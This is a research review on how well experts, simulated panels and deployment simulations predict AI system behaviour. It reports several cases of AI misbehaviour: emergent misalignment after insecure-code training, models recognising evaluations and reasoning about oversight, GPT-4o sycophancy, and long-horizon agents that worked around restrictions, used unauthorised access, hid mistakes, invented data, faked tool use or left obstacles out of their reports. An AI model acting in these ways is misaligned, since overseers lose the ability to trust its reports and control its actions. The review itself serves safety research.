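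The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI system than from a less capable one, although the instructions said the more capable system could do everything the other could. The researchers used simulated estimates to fill in the other attack scenarios, so those results may be too low, though nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth.

To check estimates against a known answer, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the other agents' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

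Most of this accuracy came from knowing the agents' identities. When the researchers replaced the agents' names with anonymous labels and withheld the benchmark descriptions, the correlation between estimated and true Cybench scores fell from 0.97 to −0.22. This is a concern for safety teams because an unreleased assistant has no public reputation for a panel to draw on.

The simulated experts were overconfident too. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Agreement among them is also weak evidence that they are right. Experts with different roles but the same underlying model differed by 2.4 percentage points before discussion and only 0.5 afterwards. Experts with the same role but different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. A team that wants a second opinion is therefore better off using a different model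 than giving the same model a different role.

Simulated panels are most clearly useful for finding faults in the questions. In a repeat of the ransomware study, simulated experts gave unexpectedly low estimates of the ransom that a successful attacker would collect. The briefing said that 30 per cent of victims paid, and that the ransom was $550,000 when they did. The question was about victims who paid, but four of the five experts in each panel had started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human ones. A facilitator could test a questionnaire this way before asking nine people to spend a month on it.

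Cooke's weights can also be applied to simulated experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that the weights help most when some models in a panel are unreliable. If all the models are good, a simple vote does about as well.

### Doubts among risk modellers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed this kind of work. The participants thought that useful estimates require people who know both the field at risk and how AI systems work, and that such people are rare. They were unsure whether good general forecasters could replace them on technical questions.

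Jackson and colleagues argue that researchers ask experts for probabilities partly because existing tests don't measure what they need for a risk model. When researchers rely heavily on experts, the resulting probabilities hide how weak the tests are. In the malware workshop, for example, a better test would have settled much of the argument between the two groups.

Adding detail to a risk model may not help either. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45. Most modellers assume the quantities are independent, although an AI system good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Many participants doubted that the available data justified more complicated models, which can look more accurate than they are.

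Using simulated experts is also circular, because they are built on the same kind of system whose risks they estimate. A more capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and answer differently, much as a model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Policymakers may also be reluctant to accept a model's answers, even if they are accurate.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody can compare estimates of catastrophic risk with outcomes, because the catastrophes haven't happened. An insurer, by contrast, can check a flood model against records of floods. Workshop participants found no full substitute for this kind of check, but they suggested changing each uncertain number in a model to see whether the conclusion changes. Jackson and colleagues also suggest comparing models built on different assumptions. Two models' estimates of the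 expected damage might differ tenfold, but if the same safeguard reduces the damage most in both, that is enough for many decisions.

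## How well AI researchers predict experiments and use

Someone who predicts the result of an experiment, unlike someone who estimates the risk of a catastrophe, will usually learn within weeks whether she was right. Researchers have recorded a number of such predictions before the people making them knew the answer. Few of these people worked on AI safety, and hardly any of them predicted how a released system would behave. (OpenAI's forecasts of its own models' behaviour in production are an exception.)

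### A survey about a surprising result

In *Emergent Misalignment* (early 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not mentioning them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AIs should enslave humans. It did not do this when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason.

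They discovered the effect by accident, as Owain Evans, who leads the research group Truthful AI, explained in an interview with Filan (2025). The group had trained the model for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own behaviour, and noticed that it rated itself as poorly aligned. Jan Betley started asking it open-ended questions to see whether this was true. Evans was sceptical at first because he thought the training might simply have broken the model.

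Before publishing, the group surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Each rated how surprising they would find each item on a long list that mixed the real experimental results with other plausible ones. In his announcement, which Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes, Evans said that researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

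Mixing real and invented results in a long list is a clever design. If a researcher is shown only one result and asked how surprising it is, she can guess that somebody finds it surprising. With the mixed list, she can't tell which results are real. Her ratings of the invented results also show whether she finds everything surprising.

It is harder to say how much the survey proves. Evans summarised the ratings in words rather than numbers. He called it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, so it may have had few respondents. Ratings of surprise are also vaguer than probabilities, because one person might call a result "very surprising" if she gave it a 1 per cent chance and another if she gave it 20 per cent. Evans presented the survey as a test of whether AI safety researchers could have predicted the results,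 so the respondents were probably closer to safety staff than the participants in most other prediction studies. But they were judging a model that the researchers had deliberately trained badly in a laboratory and that no company had released.

### The size of the effect

Some critics think the result was less surprising than the headlines suggested. The best-known figure, 20 per cent misaligned answers, comes from questions the researchers had selected. On the questions they had registered in advance, the model gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues also got about 6 per cent when they trained an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the same kind of code. Evans says weaker models generally showed much less of the effect.

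The measurements are unreliable too. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers several times, changing the judge model and the treatment of borderline scores. The share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also trained a small model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and the judge still rated 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers as misaligned. Almost any strange training might therefore produce a rate of 5 or 6 per cent.

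However, Betley and colleagues' model showed no misalignment after training on secure code, which was also a narrow and unusual dataset. Evans reports a much higher rate of misalignment with GPT-4.1, a newer model, and Turner's group reached 40 per cent with other training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour.

The objection is strong against any precise claim about the size of the effect. It is weaker against the survey, because the respondents seem to have been most surprised by the kind of thing the model said, and a model that praises Hitler in one answer out of twenty is still strange. But the objection matters a great deal for numerical predictions. If a researcher had predicted that fewer than 10 per cent of the answers would be misaligned, Gupta and colleagues could have shown her to be right or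 wrong using the same answers, just by changing the judge. She would have needed to fix the questions, the judge and the cut-off when she made the prediction.

### Hindsight bias

When the paper came out, a number of people said its result was obvious. thezvi collected some of these reactions in *On Emergent Misalignment*. One commenter thought it fairly straightforward that a model trained to act against users in one area would do so in others. Evans replied that researchers who had not known the results did not expect them. The commenter accepted this but said he disagreed with those researchers. Another person said he had predicted the result, but thezvi checked and found he had predicted only that changing some of a model's preferences would affect others in unpredictable ways.

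Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average. Those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. In another experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates.

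People also misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they asked them to recall their estimates. If students thought an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

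In *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (1977), Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found the same bias in judgments of scientific results. People who had learned the result of a first trial were more confident that it would happen again than people who had only been asked to imagine that result. The bias shrank but did not disappear when people who knew the result also had to explain how the opposite could have happened.

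A safety engineer who says after an incident that she always doubted the assistant may be sincere and still wrong. Asking her more carefully won't help much, because her memory has changed. The team can find out what she expected only if she wrote it down before she knew what happened.

### Choosing the better of two research ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether experts could tell which of two research ideas would work better, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. The right answer was the idea that had won on more of the benchmarks in a published paper. They used 45 pairs on five topics in language processing, including alignment, and recruited five researchers for each topic, 25 in total. Each judgment took about nine minutes.

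The majority of each panel chose the right idea for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent), about the same as chance. Complicated mathematics often led the experts to choose an idea that did not work.

Wen and colleagues also calculated how well the experts would have done if only the best person on each topic had answered. The answer was 60 per cent, but they chose the best people using scores on those same pairs. Each topic had about nine pairs. If five people guess independently on nine pairs, the best of them will get about 69 per cent right on average, so 60 per cent is not evidence of skill. If a safety team finds that one member predicted most of last year's problems, it should allow for the same selection effect before relying on her.

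Agreement among the experts was equally uninformative. Individuals agreed with the majority of their panel 75 per cent of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 per cent of the time, because each person's vote counts towards the majority.

The experts may still have had some skill. A panel that was right 60 per cent of the time in the long run would do this badly on 45 pairs about once in twelve tries. Wen and colleagues had also chosen pairs that were harder than average. Their own system, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs, got 64 per cent of these pairs right but 77 per cent of a larger set of 1,585. Without this training, the same model did no better than chance. So the results were partly predictable, at least for a forecaster that had seen thousands of earlier cases with their answers, and few researchers get that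 much feedback.

These experts were not safety staff, and they predicted benchmark scores rather than behaviour in use. People who run safety experiments may not do much better. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), three or four researchers, including the one running the experiment, predicted the main results of each of six experiments and were often wrong.

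### Predictions by AI models

Most newer work on predicting machine-learning results tests AI models instead of people. It is still useful to safety teams because they may ask a model for forecasts, and because it shows how to score forecasts fairly.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models predict how 269 changes to a program would affect its score on one of eight tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82 per cent of the time about whether the score would rise or fall. Its predictions accounted for about half the variation in how much the scores changed. That share ranged from 94 per cent for a program that detects abusive comments to 39 per cent for one that identifies dog breeds.

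Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated how much the score would change. When a score rose by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted a rise of only about 1.2. This is partly because the comparison starts from the outcomes. A forecaster who is unsure should predict something moderate, so her forecasts will look too small next to the largest changes. When the comparison starts from the forecasts instead, Opus 5.5's predictions were slightly too large. The published figures imply that when it predicted a change of one standard deviation, the real change averaged about 0.8.

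A safety team that reviews only its worst incidents will find that nearly everyone underestimated them, and may conclude without enough evidence that its members are complacent. To find out whether they are, the team needs to review every prediction its members made about whether a serious problem would occur.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They compared the models' errors with those of a simple rule, that the next score will be the same as the last one, and with an estimate of the smallest error that random variation allows. The best models' errors are about halfway between the two. For a safety team, the equivalent of the simple rule is A3, the assumption that the new model has the last model's faults at similar rates. An engineer's predictions about the new assistant are useful only if they are more accurate than predictions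 based on A3.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts chose experiments and interpreted the results, but the study did not test how well they predicted scores. The most successful of them began by measuring how much the score varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Without measuring run-to-run variation, a team can't tell whether its prediction was wrong or the test was noisy.

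### Forecasting misalignment from training data

By September 2026, researchers could partly predict the kind of effect that had surprised people in early 2025. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on particular data would make a fault such as flattery or deception more common. They measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the fault increased than to one where it did not. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Leading AI models scored between 48 and 65 per cent when simply asked for a probability.

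Their own forecaster scored 80 per cent. It combines four pieces of information:

- how often the fault had increased after earlier training runs
- how strongly the new data encourages that fault
- how strongly the data encourages bad behaviour in general
- how often the model showed the fault before training

Chen and colleagues also gave these four figures to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and asked it to combine them. It ranked the cases almost as well, at 78.5 per cent, but its probabilities were much worse. They measured this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. Their forecaster scored 0.134 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.206.

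The fault increased in about 22 per cent of the cases. Answering "22 per cent" every time would have given a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17, which is better than GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Forecasters can be good at judging which cases are riskier and still give bad probabilities because they ignore how often the outcome occurs. A safety team can look up that base rate in its records of earlier releases before anyone makes a forecast.

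The main tests included no human forecasters for comparison, and the outcomes were answers to multiple-choice questions in a laboratory. The questions also specified the fault in advance. Participants in the 2025 survey were shown the possible results, whereas Betley and colleagues had to notice an effect that nobody had thought to ask about. Chen and colleagues suggest predicting whether a dataset will cause any kind of misalignment, but have not yet tested this.

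### Knowing which questions one can answer

Experts who predict badly overall may still know which of their predictions to trust. The best evidence comes from the natural sciences. In *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), experts tried to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The researchers matched each expert to questions in their own specialty, from a full set of 405. The experts, three quarters of whom had doctorates, got only about 20 per cent of the answers right.

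The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5 per cent on the questions they gave the lowest rating and about 80 per cent on those they gave the highest. Their overall accuracy was so low that they can't have given the highest rating very often.

AI models got between 14 and 26 per cent of the answers right, so the better ones beat the experts. But the models' feasibility ratings were almost useless for predicting their accuracy, which was about 20 per cent whatever rating they gave. The human ratings even predicted which questions the models would get right.

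This seems to conflict with Kahneman and Klein's view that professionals often don't know where their expertise ends, but the two may concern different questions. A chemist can often tell whether a result follows from an established principle. There are few such principles for AI models, so an engineer may feel that the assistant's behaviour at a locked folder is easy to predict merely because she has seen it stop when files were missing.

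The participants were natural scientists and the outcomes had nothing to do with AI, so a safety team should check whether the finding holds for its own members. With little extra effort, it can ask them alongside each prediction, "Could we answer this without running the test?" After twenty or thirty results, the team will have some idea whether predictions were right more often when people answered yes. If they were, the team can devote more of its testing time to the predictions where people answered no.

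### Developers' forecasts of their own speed

METR, which reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, ran a trial in which people predicted the effect of AI tools in real use (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

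| Who made the estimate | When | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | Before the trial | 39% less |
| Machine-learning researchers | Before the trial | 38% less |
| The developers | Before the trial | 24% less |
| The developers | After the trial | 20% less |
| METR's measurement | | 19% more |

The developers and the outside experts were all wrong about the direction of the effect, and the experts' forecasts were further off. METR's measurement was uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent more time, but even a 2 per cent increase is far from the forecasts.

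The fourth row is the most worrying for safety teams. These developers had just spent many hours working with and without the tools, and still thought AI had made them faster. They never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Similarly, an engineer who has used an assistant every day for months may be sure that it tells her about every obstacle, because she doesn't learn about the ones it leaves out.

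Such results can go out of date quickly. METR began a second study with newer tools in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. Many developers had also held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so METR thought the study probably understated the benefit. The developers' earlier forecast of 24 per cent was badly wrong for the tools of early 2025 but may have been about right for those a year later, so a prediction about an AI system should name the version.

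The METR trial is closer to testing predictions about deployed systems than the laboratory studies are, because it used commercially available tools and real tasks. But it measured how fast people worked, not whether a model did anything unsafe, and the forecasters were developers, economists and machine-learning researchers rather than safety staff.

### How people generalise from what they have seen

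In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people predict what a model will do next from what they have seen it do. They showed people a question, told them whether a model or a person had answered it correctly, and asked whether the same model or person would be able to answer a different question. They collected nearly 19,000 such judgments across 79 kinds of task.

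People were poor at predicting from a language model's answers which other questions it would get right. A person who can solve a hard physics problem can nearly always do simple arithmetic, but a language model at the time might fail at it. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their successes had encouraged people to trust them with questions they then got wrong.

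This result is now mainly of historical interest because the models are long obsolete, the participants were members of the public who answered online, and the outcomes were answers to test questions. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with safety engineers and a current model, though a company could easily do so. A facilitator could show each engineer ten records of the assistant at work, ask her to predict what it did in ten others, and then compare her predictions with the logs.

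### Keeping a log of predictions

The simplest way for a safety team to learn how well it predicts is to write its predictions down before each test or release. For A4 (when something blocks its way, the assistant stops and says so), an entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | In what share of 500 jobs with a locked folder will the assistant get in another way and not mention it? |
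| Version | The one the team will release on Monday |
| Best guess and range | 2%, and 90% sure that it is between 0.5% and 6% |
| The last model's figure | 3% |
| Could we answer this without the test? (1 to 5) | 2 |
| How we will score it | Two people read each log separately and apply a written definition of "mention" |

The team should also log some questions with yes-or-no answers, because it can score these with very little work. Suppose an engineer gives a 20 per cent chance that the company will withdraw the assistant within a month. Her Brier score on this question is (0.2 − 0)², or 0.04, if the company keeps it and (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, if the company withdraws it. One such score means little, but after fifty questions she can compare her average with what she would have got by giving the base rate every time. (Cooke's method scores ranges rather than yes-or-no forecasts.)

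The log has to include every prediction, even the dull ones that come true, because people who record only their worries will seem far-sighted whenever one is confirmed. Everyone making predictions also needs to enter their own and be unable to change them afterwards.

The survey behind *Emergent Misalignment* suggests another use for unpublished results. When a test produces something odd, the engineer who ran it could wait a day before telling her colleagues and meanwhile ask them to assign a probability to each of ten possible results, including the real one. If they gave the real result a very low probability, they were relying on a false assumption, and they can look for other decisions that depend on it.

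## Comparing expectations with deployed behaviour

A safety team can score a prediction about a released model only if it measures the model's behaviour after release by the same rules it used for the prediction. OpenAI did this in 2026 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Its study tests assumptions A1 to A3 of the invented release fairly directly. The evidence on A4 and A5 is weaker because most of it comes from accounts of failures.

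### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast a new model's behaviour by replaying conversations that people had with the old one. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
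3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the list of misbehaviours and the instructions for detecting each one. Count how often each occurs in the simulated replies, and record that rate as the forecast.
5. After the release, count again in real conversations, following the same instructions, and compare.

The fourth step prevents a problem critics found in measurements of emergent misalignment, where changing the judge could change whether the same prediction was scored as right or wrong.

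OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecasts of how often models would misbehave with how often they did. It used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Software removed identifying details, and another model judged whether each reply showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or falsely claiming to have finished a job. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and people using OpenAI's coding agent, so the main results describe ordinary chat. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 7.

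Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. For the earlier releases, the researchers ran the simulation after the fact. They registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### Changes in what users ask

Assumption A1 is that requests will resemble those customers sent to the previous model. If A1 is false, a forecast made from old conversations should be inaccurate. But a forecast can also be inaccurate because the simulation differs from the real product, for instance in how web search works.

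To separate the effect of changing requests from the effect of the simulated environment, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's users, then on conversations from GPT-5.4's own users. Only the requests differed, so any gap between the two runs came from the change in requests. They then compared the second run with GPT-5.4's behaviour in deployment. Both sets of requests came from the same users, so the gap came from the simulated environment.

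The environment caused most of the largest errors. The worst forecast was off by a factor of 21; with a perfect environment, the worst would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the kind ChatGPT used, a problem they have since corrected.

So requests may well have changed between the two models, but not in ways that greatly altered how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved. The effect on misbehaviour is the part of A1 that matters for a release decision. The result covers one release, about three months after its predecessor and in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that it would hold after a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, if the invented assistant could run programs and its predecessor could not, no old conversation would contain the new kind of request.

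OpenAI also made forecasts from much older requests in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. This suggests that outside auditors, who can't see the private data, could still make useful forecasts from public conversations.

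WildChat is less useful for auditing agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found far larger errors in the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools and misreporting finished work. By one measure, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. An auditor could use WildChat to estimate how often a model produces hateful content, but would learn little from it about how an agent handles locked folders.

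### Tests that models recognise

Assumption A2 is that the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. Evaluation awareness is one reason to doubt this. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also had a monitoring model look for "metagaming" in GPT-5.2's written reasoning, meaning any reasoning about how it is being overseen or scored.

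| Where the records came from | GPT-5.2 called them a test | Reasoning contained metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Conventional tests | 98.9–100% | 0.8–76% |

The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people who were quizzing it or wanted help with schoolwork.

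A model that can recognise a test when asked may not be thinking about tests while it works. In about 27 per cent of runs in a suite of scheming tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that its alignment was being tested, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Nearly all of those runs came from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, and several other tests produced no such statements. The monitor also rated how much metagaming affected GPT-5.2's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 0.08 in real conversations.

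These figures are a strong reason to distrust some test scores, but a team can't tell from them whether those scores are too high or too low. Hsu and Arnesen found that models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so a team can't assume that a model behaved better in testing than it will once deployed. The team can test more on real requests, which GPT-5.2 could hardly distinguish from live traffic.

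This is harder for an assistant that edits files, because each action depends on how the computer responded to the last one. Letting an unreleased model act on a customer's real computer would risk the harm the team is trying to predict. OpenAI instead had a second model simulate the computer, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the second model had little information, a judge shown a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance, when the second model had the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past commands and their results, and read-only access to the network. Williams and colleagues published forecasts for GPT-5.5 made this way, but not how accurate they were.

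Another weakness is that the graders rely on what the model writes in its reasoning to detect several faults. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. If a later model leaves such indications out of its reasoning, the measured rate will fall even if the behaviour is just as common. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's reasoning can reveal about misbehaviour.

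### The last model's rates as a forecast

A3 is the assumption that the new model has the last model's faults at similar rates. Williams and colleagues turned it into a forecast that every rate would stay the same, and registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this forecast. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the hypothesis was not supported.

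The score measures how surprising the real count would be to somebody who believed the forecast. If *K* out of *N* replies show a fault and the forecast rate is *p*, the loss per reply is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and a lower loss is better. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for four of the categories. The last column is the simulation's loss minus the loss from assuming no change, multiplied by 100,000, so a positive number means that the simulation did worse.

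| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Total for all 20 categories | | | | +64.6 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as though it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common. The simulation did forecast almost exactly how often GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools, a rate that would have badly surprised a team that relied on A3.

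This way of scoring gives most weight to common faults. The forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low, and it worsened the simulation's score more than the forecast for calculator hacking, which was 21 times too low. A team that worries about rare but serious faults should also look at the ratios between forecast and observed rates.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also found that they had mistakenly copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The error made the simulation look better than it was, but even so, the simulation had no significant advantage (p = 0.20).

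The simulation did better when rates changed a lot. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content (such as hate or extremism) changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them. Only four of the 13 come from GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts, and the simulation got all four right.

OpenAI's usual tests, made from prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, correctly predicted the direction of change in only seven of the 13 cases. That looks no better than guessing, although three of the six misses concerned extremist content, where the tests had found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change. The result is evidence against even a weak form of A2, because a team that ignored the exact scores and used the tests only to judge whether the new model was better or worse would often have been wrong.

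For a team without a simulation, the last model's rates are a reasonably good forecast. Nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But the team can't know in advance which nine, and the last model's rate isn't a fixed number, since in a typical category it varied more from week to week within one release than between one model and the next. OpenAI sometimes changes a model's standing instructions after release, which may explain part of this variation.

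A3 also implies that the new model will have no new faults. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and a search of simulated replies would have found it before release, though OpenAI ran that search only in retrospect. A search of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misalignment. OpenAI says the method can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has a 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10 per cent, chance of containing at least one example.

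### The GPT-4o update of 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually useful because it describes what the company knew when it decided to release the update.

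An OpenAI update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back because of these impressions alone, and released it because users had responded well. It now says this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI's stated reason for releasing the model was that if people liked it in the trial, it was good for them. The company had figures to support this belief. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

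Nobody seems to have stated the other assumption, that a serious fault in the model's manner would show up in at least one test. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's rules for its models discouraged it, but no test in the release process measured it. A key assumptions check might have exposed this gap, because somebody would have had to name the test that covered sycophancy. The company may also have assumed that changes that helped separately would help together. It had combined several, including a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thinks the combination weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

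This case is not enough to show that companies should trust their testers' instincts. OpenAI's testers did notice something, but they were more worried about tone and style, and did not flag sycophancy. OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If they have misgivings about half of all releases, their misgivings about this one were weak evidence of a problem. A log of their predictions for every release would show how common such misgivings are.

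The case mildly supports A5 ("Users report serious failures within a day"). By the Sunday, two days after the release was complete, user feedback and other signals had made the problem clear. But sycophancy is a failure that users can see in the model's responses. In a separate project, OpenAI had AI reviewers read conversations with its released models. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the company's rules, so displeasure is useful evidence of a breach. The reviewers also found faults that users apparently couldn't perceive, and users won't report those.

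### Agents that went around obstacles

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure much closer to A4, the assumption that the assistant stops and says so when something blocks its way. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and was letting some employees use it. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it. OpenAI's existing tests had not detected this. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows the whole job. It then restored limited access.

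A3 and A4 failed here for the same reason. Earlier models tended to stop when blocked, and training a model to persist removed that tendency.

OpenAI designed its restrictions to keep the model away from outside systems, so its expectation that they would work was explicit. Many of its controls also relied on an unstated assumption. They approved or blocked one action at a time, which works only if a series of acceptable actions has an acceptable result. The model sometimes took steps that each looked harmless but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

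thezvi praised OpenAI's candour but did not find the failures exactly unexpected. Without a dated prediction, nobody can tell whether this view reflects foresight or hindsight bias.

OpenAI has since published incidents in which its agents misbehaved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by mid-October. In several, an agent used access that nobody had given it, and in others it hid mistakes or invented data. In two cases, a model's reasoning raised the question of whether it was acting properly, but the model carried on. In one of these, the automated grader did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem. OpenAI was relying on graders to detect such behaviour, and training may reward any that they miss.

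Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach at Hugging Face from Hugging Face, weeks after it happened. This is a problem for A5 because the team behind the invented release is waiting for reports from customers. The team might not expect that an assistant could harm someone who isn't a customer and doesn't know which company to contact.

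### Obstacles missing from GPT-6.2's reports

A4 has two parts, that the assistant stops and that it says so, and a model can get better at one while getting worse at the other. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card, the safety document released with them. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

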